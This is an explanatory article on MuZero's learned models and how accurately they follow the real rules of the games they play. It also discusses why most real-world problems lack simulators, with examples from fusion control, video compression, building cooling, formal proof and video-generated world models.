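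Training can also produce wrong values when outcomes are random. Suppose a coin toss leads to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, and a perfect random model simulates heads or tails with equal probability. For simulated steps, the loss compares the value predicted for the simulated state with the result of a separate, real toss. The two tosses differ half the time, so predicting 5 for both states gives the smallest squared error, though both predictions are wrong. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, proved that this can happen even if the model is the environment itself. They recommend a corrected loss for the model and a separate, standard loss for the values.

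MuZero's original dynamics function avoids the problem because it is deterministic. It can predict one state worth 5, the right average before the toss. Voelcker and colleagues also proved that, under certain continuity conditions, such a deterministic model always exists for a single step of prediction, but this does not guarantee that training will find it.

### Models that reconstruct what they observe

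The main alternative is to train a hidden state from which a second network can reconstruct the observation, such as the image on a screen. In the corridor, this training would push the model to record the vase whatever the reward was.

The main argument against reconstruction is that it is wasteful, because predicting images takes large networks and a lot of training, and much of an image may be irrelevant to the task. The survey *World Models* also cites a warning by Ha and Schmidhuber that a model trained only to reproduce images may capture irrelevant detail and miss features the task depends on. For example, leaving out a vase that covers four pixels adds very little to the model's error, even if the task depends on the vase.

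Reconstruction has two advantages. First, it makes a model easier to reuse, because the hidden state is not tied to one reward. If the owner of the corridor later decides that the vase matters, a model that has recorded it needs only a new reward function, while one that left it out needs more training to represent it. Second, observations give a model far more to learn from than rewards do. When rewards are as rare as in Montezuma's Revenge, a model trained only on rewards and values has almost nothing to distinguish one state from another.

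Many recent systems therefore combine the two approaches. EfficientZero, for example, adds a loss on predicted hidden states, though it does not reconstruct the image. Such losses help a model learn how states follow one another before its value estimates are accurate. Voelcker and colleagues needed one to get more than trivial performance from a value-trained model in simulated humanoid tasks. In a random environment, however, the added loss can conflict with the value loss. The added loss favours the average of the possible next hidden states, and the value of that average state need not equal the average of their values.

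*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. JEPA models predict the next hidden state instead of the next image. Training them so that the distance between hidden states reflected the cost of reaching a goal gave better plans than training on prediction alone. But according to the paper, prediction-based training should cope better with randomness and may produce more general representations.

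Leaving out irrelevant features can also make the agent perform worse. Wang and colleagues trained one network without any loss on the six features that did not affect the task. It had the lowest error of their trained models on the relevant features, yet the agent using it reached the goal only 4% of the time, compared with 75% when it used a network trained on all features. The network received its own predictions as input at the next step, and the untrained features soon drifted to values that had never occurred in training. MuZero's unrolled training gives some protection against this.

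### A proof for linear control

There is a class of problems in which learning from costs alone provably works. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, studied systems of the form

```
x_(t+1)  =  A x_t + B u_t + noise
y_t      =  C x_t + noise
cost_t   =  x_t' Q x_t + u_t' R u_t
```

The controller receives only the observation y, not the hidden state x, and chooses the input u to keep the average cost low. A prime (′) denotes a transpose, so the cost grows with the square of the state and the input. If the matrices are known, engineers can calculate the best controller exactly, so this problem is a good test for a learning method.

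The MuZero-style method starts with one long recording of the system under random inputs. It fits a quadratic formula that uses recent observations and inputs to predict the total cost over the next few steps, and extracts a hidden state from the formula. It then fits a second formula for the total cost starting one step later, which shows how the hidden state changes after an input. It uses these results to calculate a controller. With high probability, the gap between this controller's average cost and the lowest possible average cost shrinks in proportion to 1/T, up to logarithmic factors, where T is the length of the recording.

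Tian and colleagues also found a problem with predicting only one step ahead. Rotating the hidden state leaves the predicted cost unchanged, so the two formulas can describe the same state in different coordinates. They add a procedure to align the coordinates, and note that MuZero avoids the problem by predicting several steps ahead.

The proof covers a simplified relative of MuZero that has no neural network or tree search. The method also needs more data than standard methods that learn from the observations, because each cost is a single number and depends on the history in a more complicated way.

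The theorem also assumes that every part of the state eventually affects the cost. A vase that never affected the cost would violate this assumption, so the proof covers only systems in which the model cannot safely leave anything out.

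## How closely does the learned model follow the real rules?

The proof that links MuZero's loss to value equivalence covers only the policy that collected the data, and its bound is too loose to show how accurate a trained model is. Researchers have therefore tested trained models directly by comparing MuZero's play with that of programs that plan with a perfect model, turning hidden states back into pictures, and checking predicted rewards against real ones.

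### Longer searches in Go and Atari

Schrittwieser and colleagues tested the Go model by searching for much longer than in training. A training search of 800 passes took about 0.1 seconds. They gave the trained MuZero and AlphaZero up to 10 seconds per move, or about 80,000 passes at the same speed. MuZero matched AlphaZero's playing strength even in the longest searches, even though longer searches reach deeper positions and training had unrolled the model for only five moves. If the model's errors had grown quickly with depth, MuZero should have fallen behind.

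This is good but indirect evidence that the Go model is accurate enough to search with. The two programs have different networks, and MuZero was already slightly stronger at 800 passes, so better evaluations could have made up for some errors in the predicted positions.

In Atari, by contrast, MuZero's average score over the 57 games rose only slightly as the search increased to about 100 passes per move, then levelled off and dropped a little. MuZero had trained with 50 passes per move, but it played well even with a single pass, which amounts to following the policy network alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari model is less accurate than the Go model, and also that the policy network had already learned most of what the search could find. Their Atari test cannot separate these explanations because it did not include a perfect model.

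Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took trained MuZero agents for two Atari games and replaced the learned model with the game's simulator during the search. In Ms. Pacman, the score more than doubled at 625 passes. In Hero, more passes did not help even with the simulator. The Ms. Pacman gain probably overstates the learned model's errors, because the simulator also contains information that the screen does not show, such as when the ghosts will become dangerous again.

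### Turning hidden states back into pictures

To examine the learned model, Guei, Ju and colleagues trained small versions of MuZero on 9-by-9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row, on a 15-by-15 board), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong (*Demystifying MuZero Planning*, 2024). Each version had an extra network, called a decoder, that reconstructed the observation from a hidden state. The researchers ran the model forward through the moves of recorded games and compared the decoded observations with the real ones after 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps.

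In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were reliable for the first few steps but blurry by step 20. The Atari pictures were worse, especially for small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout and the ghosts in Ms. Pacman. The Breakout ball was missing even when the model computed the hidden state directly from the real screen.

Guei and colleagues also unrolled the model from the first move of a game to the last. The decoded board games still broadly followed the real ones, but the decoded Atari games drifted away. They stayed close only if the unrolling restarted from a real screen five steps earlier, the same number of steps used in training.

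The errors stayed bounded, and in Breakout and Ms. Pacman they levelled off after about 100 steps. In the board games, predictions were less accurate for the second player's moves than for the first player's. In Pong, the reward error spiked regularly because the model predicted points at slightly the wrong time. Errors were generally larger on games from early in training, which contain situations that rarely arise when the finished program plays.

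These pictures probably overstate how much the original MuZero's hidden states retain of the board or screen. The decoder's loss was part of the training, so it pushed the hidden states to keep that information, and the original MuZero has no such loss. Adding the loss had no consistent effect on playing strength. The average score fell from 383 to 359 in Breakout and rose from 3,733 to 4,529 in Ms. Pacman.

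The programs also had only two or three residual blocks, compared with 16 in DeepMind's MuZero, and trained for 60,000 steps instead of a million. DeepMind's MuZero scored about 243,000 in Ms. Pacman, compared with about 6,950 for the human tester. The poor Atari pictures therefore come from a model that had learned much less about the game than DeepMind's.

### Two hidden states for one position

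MuZero can compute a hidden state for a given moment either by applying the representation function h to the real observation or by starting from an earlier observation and unrolling the dynamics function g. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) compared the two methods in Mountain Car, a small control task in which a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. The paper plotted both series of hidden states for the same drive, and they lay in completely different regions. Repeated experiments gave the same result.

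The predictions may still be right despite the mismatch, because the network can compute the correct rewards, values and move probabilities from two very different hidden states. But the mismatch may waste training data, since what the network learns about one region of hidden states need not carry over to the other.

To test whether the unrolled states were still useful, de Vries and colleagues "blindfolded" the agents, giving them real observations only at fixed intervals and having them rely on g in between. All versions still solved Mountain Car with one observation every ten steps, although training had unrolled the model for only three. With longer gaps most versions got worse, but one, trained with an extra loss that pulled the states from g towards those from h, kept succeeding with up to 200 steps between observations. These results come from a single run of each version.

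A perfect model still had an advantage, even in small tasks. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a single-player version of AlphaZero, which had the perfect model, succeeded consistently, while MuZero succeeded in about 75% of runs. Each part of these MuZero networks had just two layers of 32 units, and the 75% average includes some settings that may have suited MuZero poorly.

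### Illegal moves and play after the end

MuZero's search does not mask illegal moves below the root or stop when a game ends, so its tree can contain positions that the rules forbid. In one Gomoku search tree, Guei and colleagues found a node where a player had put a stone on an occupied point and a line where White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The decoder drew the tree's legal positions accurately, but the impossible ones came out blurry. One tree is not enough to tell how often illegal moves occur in the search.

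Guei and colleagues counted the nodes in the search tree that lie past the end of the game. These nodes made up a growing share of the tree in the last few moves, and their share was larger in bigger searches, such as those with 1,600 passes. Near the end of a game, few real moves are left to explore, so the search has little else to add.

These nodes did little harm to the value estimates. In the example, the model still predicted that Black had won after White's late five in a row. Guei and colleagues also unrolled the model through 500 games and then for another 100 steps past the end. MuZero's training treats the end of a game as a state that repeats forever, and the model learned this well enough to keep the predicted value close to the actual result for about ten of those steps.

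Illegal moves have no such protection, and only the policy prior's low probabilities keep the search away from them.

### Legal but unfamiliar actions

A move can also be legal but rare in the training data. He and colleagues measured how well the model predicts the results of such moves. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land safely, and 20 on Breakout. For a series of h actions, they compared the real rewards u with the predicted rewards r:

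```
error  =  | sum over k = 1..h of γ^(k−1) × (u_(t+k) − r_k) |
```

This measure leaves out the value network, so it tests only the model's rewards.

The first test used actions chosen by the agents' own policies. The error was close to zero over short sequences of actions but grew with length, even within the number of steps the models were trained to predict ahead, which was 10 for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 for Breakout. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected their data.

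He and colleagues then tried every possible series of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two tasks, and ranked them by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three tasks, the error was larger for less likely series. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, perhaps because the agents' play became less varied.

Many of those series are ones that no sensible player would choose, so another test looked at better play. He and colleagues saved each agent at several points in training and used its earlier models to evaluate its later policies. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the early models made large errors in evaluating the policies that the same agent later learned. Such errors matter because a search is unlikely to find a better policy if the model undervalues it. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for the policies'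 rewards to differ much.

### Search without the policy prior

He and colleagues next tested whether the learned model could guide a search by itself. They replaced the policy prior with equal probabilities for all actions, which they call free search. They also replaced the value network with random playouts inside the model. For comparison, they ran the same searches with the true model.

| Task | Learned model, free search | Learned model, search with the prior |
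|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Worked to some degree, but far below the true model | Better than the prior alone, but below the true model |
| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Better than the prior alone, but below the true model |
| Breakout | Failed completely | No better than the prior alone |

This is a harder test than normal play. In Lunar Lander, the search could look up to 128 steps ahead with a model trained on 10 steps. MuZero normally avoids such long predictions by using its value network. With that network, the same agents played substantially better with search than with the prior alone.

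The prior helped because it kept the search on actions whose results the model could predict. He and colleagues measured the reward errors along the lines that the search explored in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps, and found smaller errors with the prior than with equal probabilities. The prior learns to copy the search's past choices, which also produced the model's training data, so the moves it rates highly are usually ones the model was trained on. The direct measurement covers one task at one point in training, but unlikely actions were linked to large errors in all three tasks.

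AlphaZero's prior mainly saves time, since every position in its tree is real and a long enough search can correct a poor prior. In MuZero, the prior also limits how far the search moves from the training data. The drawback is that a good move the agent has rarely played gets few visits, and the model may be wrong about it when the search does visit it.

An unguided search can fail even when the model is accurate. Hamrick and colleagues tried breadth-first search, which explores every action in turn without using the prior and then picks the one with the highest value. Performance collapsed with the learned model, but also with the real simulator, which left the value network as the only learned part in use. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, five passes are enough to try each of the five actions once, but choosing the one with the highest value worked much worse than following the prior.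 The value network was apparently unreliable on moves that the agent seldom made.

An unguided search can also fail because there are too many possibilities. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a chain of states in which one action moves forward and all the others lead to a dead end. With ten actions and a perfect model, 1,000 random three-step plans have a 63% chance of including the right one. For ten-step plans, the chance is about one in ten million.

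### How much does the search add?

Hamrick and colleagues also measured how much MuZero gains from search. They trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including two Atari games, Sokoban, 9-by-9 Go and three simulated control problems. During training, some versions used deep search to produce the policy targets, some to choose moves, and some for both. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of the full MuZero.

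| Use of deep search | Median of eight tasks | Ms. Pacman | 9-by-9 Go | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training targets only | 68.5% | 46.0% | 48.8% | −0.1% |
| Moves during training only | 66.7% | 57.7% | 34.5% | 27.7% |
| Both | 90.3% | 92.5% | 55.5% | 32.6% |
| Both, and moves in the final test | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A version that looked only one step ahead, and only for its training targets, reached a median of 46.7%. Most of the benefit of search therefore came during training. Searching in the final test added much less in most tasks. The two large exceptions were Go and Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings a jointed pendulum upright. In Go, the full MuZero won 72% of its games against Pachi, a program at strong amateur level, compared with 40% without search in the final test.

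Even a shallow search was useful in training. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree to two steps, the resulting policy networks still played reasonably well, even in Go and Sokoban. A model that is accurate for only a few steps can therefore provide much of what training needs.

Longer searches in the final test sometimes made play worse. Across the seven tasks other than Go, the median result with 625 passes was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual number. The real simulator gave a median gain of only about 2 points. Guei and colleagues found that more passes improved their Go and Gomoku programs, while their Pong program already had a near-perfect score. Their Breakout and Ms. Pacman programs got worse once the search reached thousands of passes. DeepMind's much larger Atari models declined only slightly in long searches.

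A test on new mazes in Minipacman, a simplified Ms. Pacman, helps to show why scores fall as the number of passes increases. Scores fell sharply beyond 125 passes with the learned model, but began to fall only at 3,125 with the real simulator. Model errors explain the earlier decline, but the later one must come from the value network or the prior.

Chang and colleagues also found in robot control that a model's accuracy alone does not determine how much search helps. They compared TD-MPC2, a program that plans with a learned model, with MR.Q, which learns a similar model but normally acts without search. They gave both the same three-step search and tested them on 17 simulated tasks. The search improved TD-MPC2 in 12 tasks and made MR.Q worse in 16, although the two models were about equally accurate overall.

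In one of these tasks, a running humanoid, MR.Q's model had less than half the state error of TD-MPC2's model and about a fifth of its error in predicted value. Search still lowered MR.Q's score by 96 points, while it raised TD-MPC2's by 67. Chang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to value estimates that were too high for the actions the search chose. The result is a reason to be careful about judging a planner by its model's accuracy, but it doesn't measure MuZero, because neither program uses MuZero's tree search.

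### Why can an inaccurate model support strong play?

Silver and colleagues had suggested that errors in AlphaZero's evaluations tend to cancel out, and Guei and colleagues argue that many of MuZero's do too. They tested this by averaging the predicted values over 15 and 30 unrolled steps, the average depths of board-game searches with 400 and more than 10,000 passes, respectively. In Go, the averages were much more accurate than single predictions. In Gomoku, the error settled at around 0.2. In Pong, averaging made no difference because the errors were consistently in the same direction.

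The search can still choose the better move when the model's errors run in the same direction. Suppose two moves are really worth 0.6 and 0.4. If the model overrates both by 0.2, the search still prefers the better one, but if it overrates only the weaker move by 0.3, the search picks the wrong one.

Guei and colleagues also argue theoretically that a long enough search still finds the best move if the average error for each move shrinks to zero. But their measurements do not show that this condition holds in a real search tree. They followed moves from recorded games, whereas a search favours the branches with the highest estimates, which are more likely to be too high. They also compared the unrolled values with the network's own evaluations of the real positions, so the test would miss any error common to both.

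A second explanation is that the policy prior keeps the search away from many of the moves that the model predicts badly. This fits the results of He and colleagues and explains why illegal moves do so little damage. It does not by itself explain why MuZero's Go play keeps improving with longer searches, because the prior does not make deep predictions along familiar lines of play more accurate.

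He and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that the model may help mainly by improving the network's internal representation. To predict rewards, values and moves several steps ahead, the network has to pick out features of the present situation that also help it choose a move now. The strongest support comes from *Muesli* (2021), which introduced a training method that matched MuZero's Atari scores without deep search. The resulting program plays directly from its policy network and uses its model to look one step ahead during training. MuZero's good Atari scores with a single pass also fit this explanation.

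The representation cannot be the whole explanation in Go, because Hamrick and colleagues' program lost almost half its normalized score there when it played the final test without search. The model must therefore also help while the program is choosing a move. The averaging result is the best available explanation of how it helps, but that result comes from a network with three residual blocks on a 9-by-9 board. DeepMind's 10-second searches used 16 blocks on a 19-by-19 board, and that experiment measured playing strength, not the errors inside the tree.

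## Why do most real-world problems lack a simulator to search over?

Researchers could check MuZero's model against the true rules because Go, Gomoku and the Atari games all run as computer programs. Few problems outside games have such a program. Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote that this had kept search out of robotics, industrial control and intelligent assistants, and they presented MuZero as a possible way to apply it there.

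Most real-world problems lack a simulator as exact and fast as AlphaZero's for several reasons, and a learned model helps with some of these more than others.

### What stands in the way

Gabriel Dulac-Arnold, Daniel Mankowitz and Todd Hester listed nine obstacles in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Some make a simulator hard to write: the agent sees only part of the system, the system changes, actions take effect after long or unknown delays, and nobody has stated exactly what counts as success. Others make it hard to do without a simulator. An agent that practises on the real system gets little data, often has only an earlier controller's records to learn from, and must not break safety limits while it learns.

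Sometimes nobody knows the laws governing a system well enough to write them down. A doctor adjusting a drug in intensive care has no equation that predicts this patient's blood pressure an hour after each possible dose. Hospital records could be used to train a model, but they mostly contain doses that doctors thought sensible. The model would probably be least reliable for unusual doses, just as MuZero's reward predictions were worse for actions it rarely chose.

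In other cases scientists know the laws, but working out their consequences takes too long. The equations of fluid flow describe how air moves through a building, yet computing a detailed solution for one setting of the vents can take hours. A search would need hundreds of such solutions before every decision.

Poker has simple rules that a program can apply exactly, but a player cannot see the other hands, so the search has no definite position to start from. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that MuZero does not directly address such games. Physical tasks have the same difficulty. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay by World Labs, a company that builds 3D world models, distinguishes the complete state of the world at one moment from an agent's partial observations of it. A robot facing a closed box can run a physics engine only after guessing the weight of the contents.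 MuZero's hidden state draws on past observations, so it can reflect the weight once the robot has tried to lift the box.

People are also hard to simulate. A chess opponent is unpredictable too, but the rules limit the replies and one side's gain is the other's loss, so a plan that works against the best reply works at least as well against any other. Planning for the worst case does not work in traffic, because a driver who expected the worst from every other car would never join a motorway. Replaying recorded traffic does not solve the problem, because the recorded cars will not brake when the simulated car pulls out in front of them.

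Machines also wear out. In a cooling plant, filters clog, pumps lose efficiency and the building's occupants change, so a simulator that engineers calibrated in spring may be wrong by autumn. A learned model goes out of date too, and plans based on it will suit the old conditions until it is retrained. But engineers can retrain it on new measurements without working out which part of the plant has changed.

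Finally, many tasks, unlike chess, have no fixed list of actions or endings. An assistant arranging a trip can send any message to anyone, and no rule determines when the trip is well arranged. Sampled MuZero can search over a few suggested actions when the full list is too long, but someone still has to decide what counts as success.

A learned model also needs experience to learn from. Oh (2026) points out in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* that trial and error in robotics and driving can be costly, slow or unsafe. No company could collect as much experience from a single cooling plant as MuZero got from each Atari game.

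### A simulator that takes one second per step

Suppose a simulator takes one second to compute a step, and a search makes 800 passes per decision, each adding one new state. The decision then takes 800 seconds. If a network predicts the next state in one millisecond, the same search takes 0.8 seconds.

| | Simulator inside the search | Learned model inside the search |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | 13 minutes 20 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
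| An episode of 100 decisions | 22 hours 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| A million episodes on 1,000 machines | 2.5 years | 22 hours |

These figures exclude the time needed to carry out the chosen actions. If the environment is the same one-second simulator, those 100 million steps add about 28 hours on 1,000 machines in either column. With the learned model, the simulator still has to run, but for only one step per decision instead of 801.

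Adding machines speeds up training more easily than it speeds up a single decision, because each search pass uses the results of earlier passes. A simulator can therefore be good enough to produce training data but too slow for planning in real time.

### A fusion reactor with a simulator

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a network to control the 19 magnetic coils of TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. The network trained entirely in a plasma simulator that physicists had already written, then controlled the real machine without further training. It produced plasmas of several shapes and held two separate plasmas in the machine at once.

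The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a system behaves in a simulator and how it behaves in reality. Degrave and colleagues reduced its effects by varying uncertain physical quantities during training, so that the controller could not depend on one exact value. They also used rewards and ended training episodes early to keep the controller away from conditions that the simulator was known to represent poorly. This second method works only if the designers know where their simulator is wrong.

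The controller had to choose new voltages 10,000 times a second, which left 0.1 milliseconds per decision. A one-millisecond network call would be ten times too slow, and a search that made 800 such calls in a row would take as long as 8,000 decisions. The team therefore controlled the real machine with a small network that turned measurements directly into voltages, without any search.

This success suggests that a simulator need not be perfect to be useful. It does not specifically support MuZero's approach, since it involved a hand-written simulator, a different learning algorithm and no tree search. A MuZero-style model trained on the same simulator would have reproduced the simulator's errors and added others.

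### MuZero and YouTube's videos

The best-known use of MuZero outside games is in video compression. The program libvpx compresses videos into VP9, a format YouTube uses. For each frame, libvpx needs a number from 0 to 255 that determines how much detail to discard. Because the total amount of data is limited, data used on one frame is unavailable for later ones, so the choices form a sequence much like moves in a game.

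Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues trained MuZero to choose these numbers (*MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, 2022). Some videos are much harder to compress than others, so a raw quality score is a poor reward. The researchers instead rewarded the agent for beating its own past results on the same video. The compressed videos were on average 6.28% smaller than those from libvpx's standard method at the same measured quality. DeepMind reported the same year that the system was running on part of YouTube's live traffic, where it reduced the amount of data by an average of 4%.

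The result confirms part of MuZero's promise, because the system worked outside the laboratory and beat a hand-tuned method. But libvpx is itself an exact simulator of the task. It takes a setting for a frame and returns the compressed result. It is slow, and a search would have to copy its internal state at every branch, so a learned model is a practical substitute. MuZero could also practise on libvpx as often as the computing budget allowed, and bad choices did no damage.

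DeepMind later applied MuZero to another computing task. *Optimizing Memory Mapping Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced a variant that decides where a machine-learning chip stores its data, to make programs run faster. The researchers framed the task as a single-player game with explicit rules. These applications are evidence that MuZero can plan for systems that take a lot of time or computation to query, but weaker evidence that it can plan for systems whose laws nobody knows.

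### Cooling buildings without a simulator

Commercial cooling is closer to the problems that Schrittwieser and colleagues had in mind. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live tests at two facilities, run jointly by DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane Technologies. The team had no simulator to train in, so they used records from the facilities. The new controller cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other.

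Their program learned to estimate the long-term value of each possible action from the recorded data, then chose a good action that satisfied the operators' constraints. Unlike MuZero, it did not search through a tree of predicted states. Estimating values directly avoids feeding a model's predictions back into the model, but the estimates still depend on how well the records cover the available actions.

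The paper lists evaluation as one of the main difficulties. A researcher can rerun an Atari game with a different program, but a building never has exactly the same weather and demand twice, so a fall in energy use after a change of program may have other causes. Without a simulator, designers have trouble both planning and checking whether the plan worked.

MuZero Unplugged would be a natural candidate for such a plant because it needs only recordings, but its published tests used Atari games and simulated robots. The cooling results show that reinforcement learning can save energy without a simulator, but not whether MuZero's search would save more.

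### Formal proof keeps its rules engine

Some valuable problems outside games have an exact simulator. In the 2020 announcement of MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues noted that researchers had already applied AlphaZero to chemistry and quantum physics. Mathematical proof is an even clearer case, because the program Lean can check every step of a proof written in its formal language.

DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024 and described in *Nature* in 2025, combines a language model with a tree search inspired by AlphaZero. A state is the list of statements that remain to be proved, and an action is a tactic, a line of text that applies some method of proof. Lean either rejects the tactic or returns the new list, and the proof is finished when the list is empty. AlphaProof's network suggests tactics and estimates how much work remains, but Lean supplies the states.

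At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems. A second program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth, and together they scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. Some solutions took days of computing.

Lean's rules are exact, the state is fully visible, no other agent acts and nothing wears out. A tactic can contain almost any text, so the possible actions can't all be listed, but this matters little because Lean can check whatever the network writes. Replacing Lean with a learned model would not be worthwhile, because Lean would still have to check the result. Errors in MuZero's values can cancel out over many branches, but a single invalid step ruins a proof.

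Lean does not guarantee that a formal statement means what its author intended. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand. Mistranslating a problem is the same kind of mistake as giving a game-playing program the wrong rules, and it could have led to a valid proof of the wrong statement.

### Simulators learned from video

Since 2024, developers have also trained networks to imitate environments directly, often from large collections of video. Google DeepMind's Genie models are the best-known examples. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced Genie 2 as a source of training environments. Given a single image, it generates a 3D scene that a person or a program can explore with a keyboard and mouse. According to NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, the abstract of a talk by its makers, Genie 3 was the first general world model to respond in real time, at 24 frames per second and 720p. Users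 could also type instructions to change the scene as it ran.

Genie has no hand-written game engine. A Genie researcher explains in Google's *Ask a Techspert* that the network itself produces everything that happens, including spilled water and a ball that rolls when bumped. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announces a version with sound, more realistic physics and human movement, and guidance from Google's Gemini models. Gemini breaks a request for a complicated event into steps, watches the scene, and adjusts the steps if the user intervenes.

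Genie researchers told heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs* that they were thinking mainly of robotics and disaster simulation rather than entertainment, because real practice in those fields is expensive or dangerous. Driving companies use such models for similar reasons. The encyclopedia article *Genie (AI model)* reports that the robotaxi company Waymo adapted Genie 3 in February 2026 to generate matching camera images and lidar (laser-based distance measurements) for events its cars rarely meet. The Chinese carmaker XPeng uses its own model, X-World, to run simulated tests, do reinforcement learning and generate rare driving scenes, according to *世界模型* (2026) in 科技日报 (*Science and Technology Daily*).

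Unlike recorded traffic, a learned driving simulator can generate other cars that react to the simulated one. But their reactions are only as good as the examples the model learned from. The rare events that make such a simulator attractive have the fewest examples, so a realistic picture of a near-collision does not establish that real drivers would behave that way.

The Genie models also fail to keep their scenes consistent. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, and that longer sessions can still produce visual errors. The NeurIPS abstract had credited Genie 3 with consistency "for minutes", so consistency is evidently measured loosely. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of a visitor who walks around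 a castle and returns to find an extra tower. A film-maker might accept that error, but it would make the model unreliable for planning a robot's route around the castle.

World Labs classifies Genie 3 as a renderer, a model that produces images for people to look at, and puts its own real-time video model in the same class. A simulator, in its terms, produces the state: shapes, positions and movements that a program can measure and compute with. World Labs argues that renderers are designed to produce plausible pictures rather than accurate physics, and so cannot be trusted to train a robot. Google DeepMind is more hopeful and has presented the Genie models as training grounds for agents since Genie 2.

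*From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 200 works, describes the errors in more detail. Objects appear or vanish without cause, shapes drift over long sequences, collisions defy physics, and the same action has different effects at different times. According to the survey, these faults occur because such models learn which images tend to follow which instead of solving equations of motion. It found more progress in letting users control and interact with a scene than in guaranteeing physical laws.

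The survey also found that only six of the 163 systems it examined let a program query the objects or physical quantities in a scene while the simulation ran. A planner has to know whether a branch has reached the goal or caused a crash. It can query a chess engine for the state of the game, but with most video models it needs a second network to judge the pictures, and that network can also be wrong.

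Speed is another obstacle. If one copy of the model ran at normal playing speed, searching 800 possible futures of ten seconds each would take two hours and 13 minutes per decision. Measured planning times are shorter than this but still long. In Meta's tests of V-JEPA 2 (2025), a model that predicts hidden states instead of images, planning one action of a robot arm took about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a video-generating model.

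Some developers keep hand-written physics and use a network only for the appearance. According to the 科技日报 article, a team led by Fudan University professor Zhang Lihua released Fysiverse in July 2026, in which a physics engine calculates what will happen and a generative model then draws it. Other developers have language models write the simulator as code. In either case, a program can read the state directly, though the written physics can still be wrong.

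### Planning at several timescales

MuZero predicts one action at a time, which makes distant goals hard to reach. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a hierarchy of models trained on recorded observations and actions, without rewards.

Each level has its own hidden states, and one step at a given level covers two steps of the level below. To plan, the program encodes an image of the goal and looks at the top level for a series of broad actions whose predicted result is close to the encoded goal. The first predicted state on that path becomes the target for the next level down, and this repeats until the bottom level chooses actual movements. The program carries out some of them, observes the result and plans again. It finds actions by gradually adjusting candidates to reduce the distance to the target, rather than by tree search.

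The clearest gain came in a simulated maze, where a four-legged robot had to walk to a distant point. A model with one level succeeded in 18% of attempts, two levels in 39%, three in 73% and four in 63%. Three levels also needed less computation than one. When Zhang and colleagues made all three levels share one kind of hidden state, the success rate fell to little more than half, so the longer steps explain only part of the improvement.

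The upper levels kept the robot's position and lost the details of its legs, which move too fast to predict far ahead. MuZero's training encourages its model to keep whatever affects rewards, whereas this method favours whatever is predictable. In another test, the upper levels lost track of a second object that moved around the rooms and sometimes jumped to a random place. Ignoring that object was harmless, but a person stepping into a robot's path could be just as hard to predict, and a high-level plan that left the person out would depend on the lower levels to avoid a collision.

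More levels do not always help. In Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, the three-level model did badly even with the most computation. Zhang and colleagues suspect it had too little training data. The recordings are short, so only 58% of the usual examples were long enough for three levels, and 14% for four. They also tested the method offline on recorded videos of real robots, but no physical robot carried out the plans.

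*WARP-JEPA* (2026), a follow-up, warns that a bad target at a high level passes its error down to the levels below. It also replaces the slow adjustment of actions with a network that proposes them directly. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) uses a related idea that resembles MuZero's policy prior. One part of the model suggests likely actions and another predicts their results. Compared with earlier models in this family, success rose from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks, and planning was 32 times faster.

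All of these models need records that pair actions with their results, and such records are scarce. The 科技日报 article says that internet videos number in the hundreds of millions, while developers collect robot data by having people in motion-capture suits repeat movements or by letting robots make mistakes on real production lines. Ordinary videos can teach a model that cups fall, but they contain much less information about how hard a particular robot hand can squeeze a cup before it breaks.

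## What can a designer no longer guarantee, read or change?

A learned model makes search possible where nobody can write a fast, exact simulator. But designers can no longer do several things that AlphaZero's rules engine allowed.

| With a rules engine, a designer can | In MuZero |
|---|---|
| Guarantee that every line in the search is legal | For the next move only |
| Read a line as a sequence of positions | Only with an added decoder, which can be wrong |
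| Change one rule and leave the rest alone | In the environment, but the model needs retraining |
| Test the model apart from the player | In part, and the result depends on which moves the test uses |
| Trace a bad move to the model or to the judgement of positions | Roughly, and usually only with a simulator for comparison |

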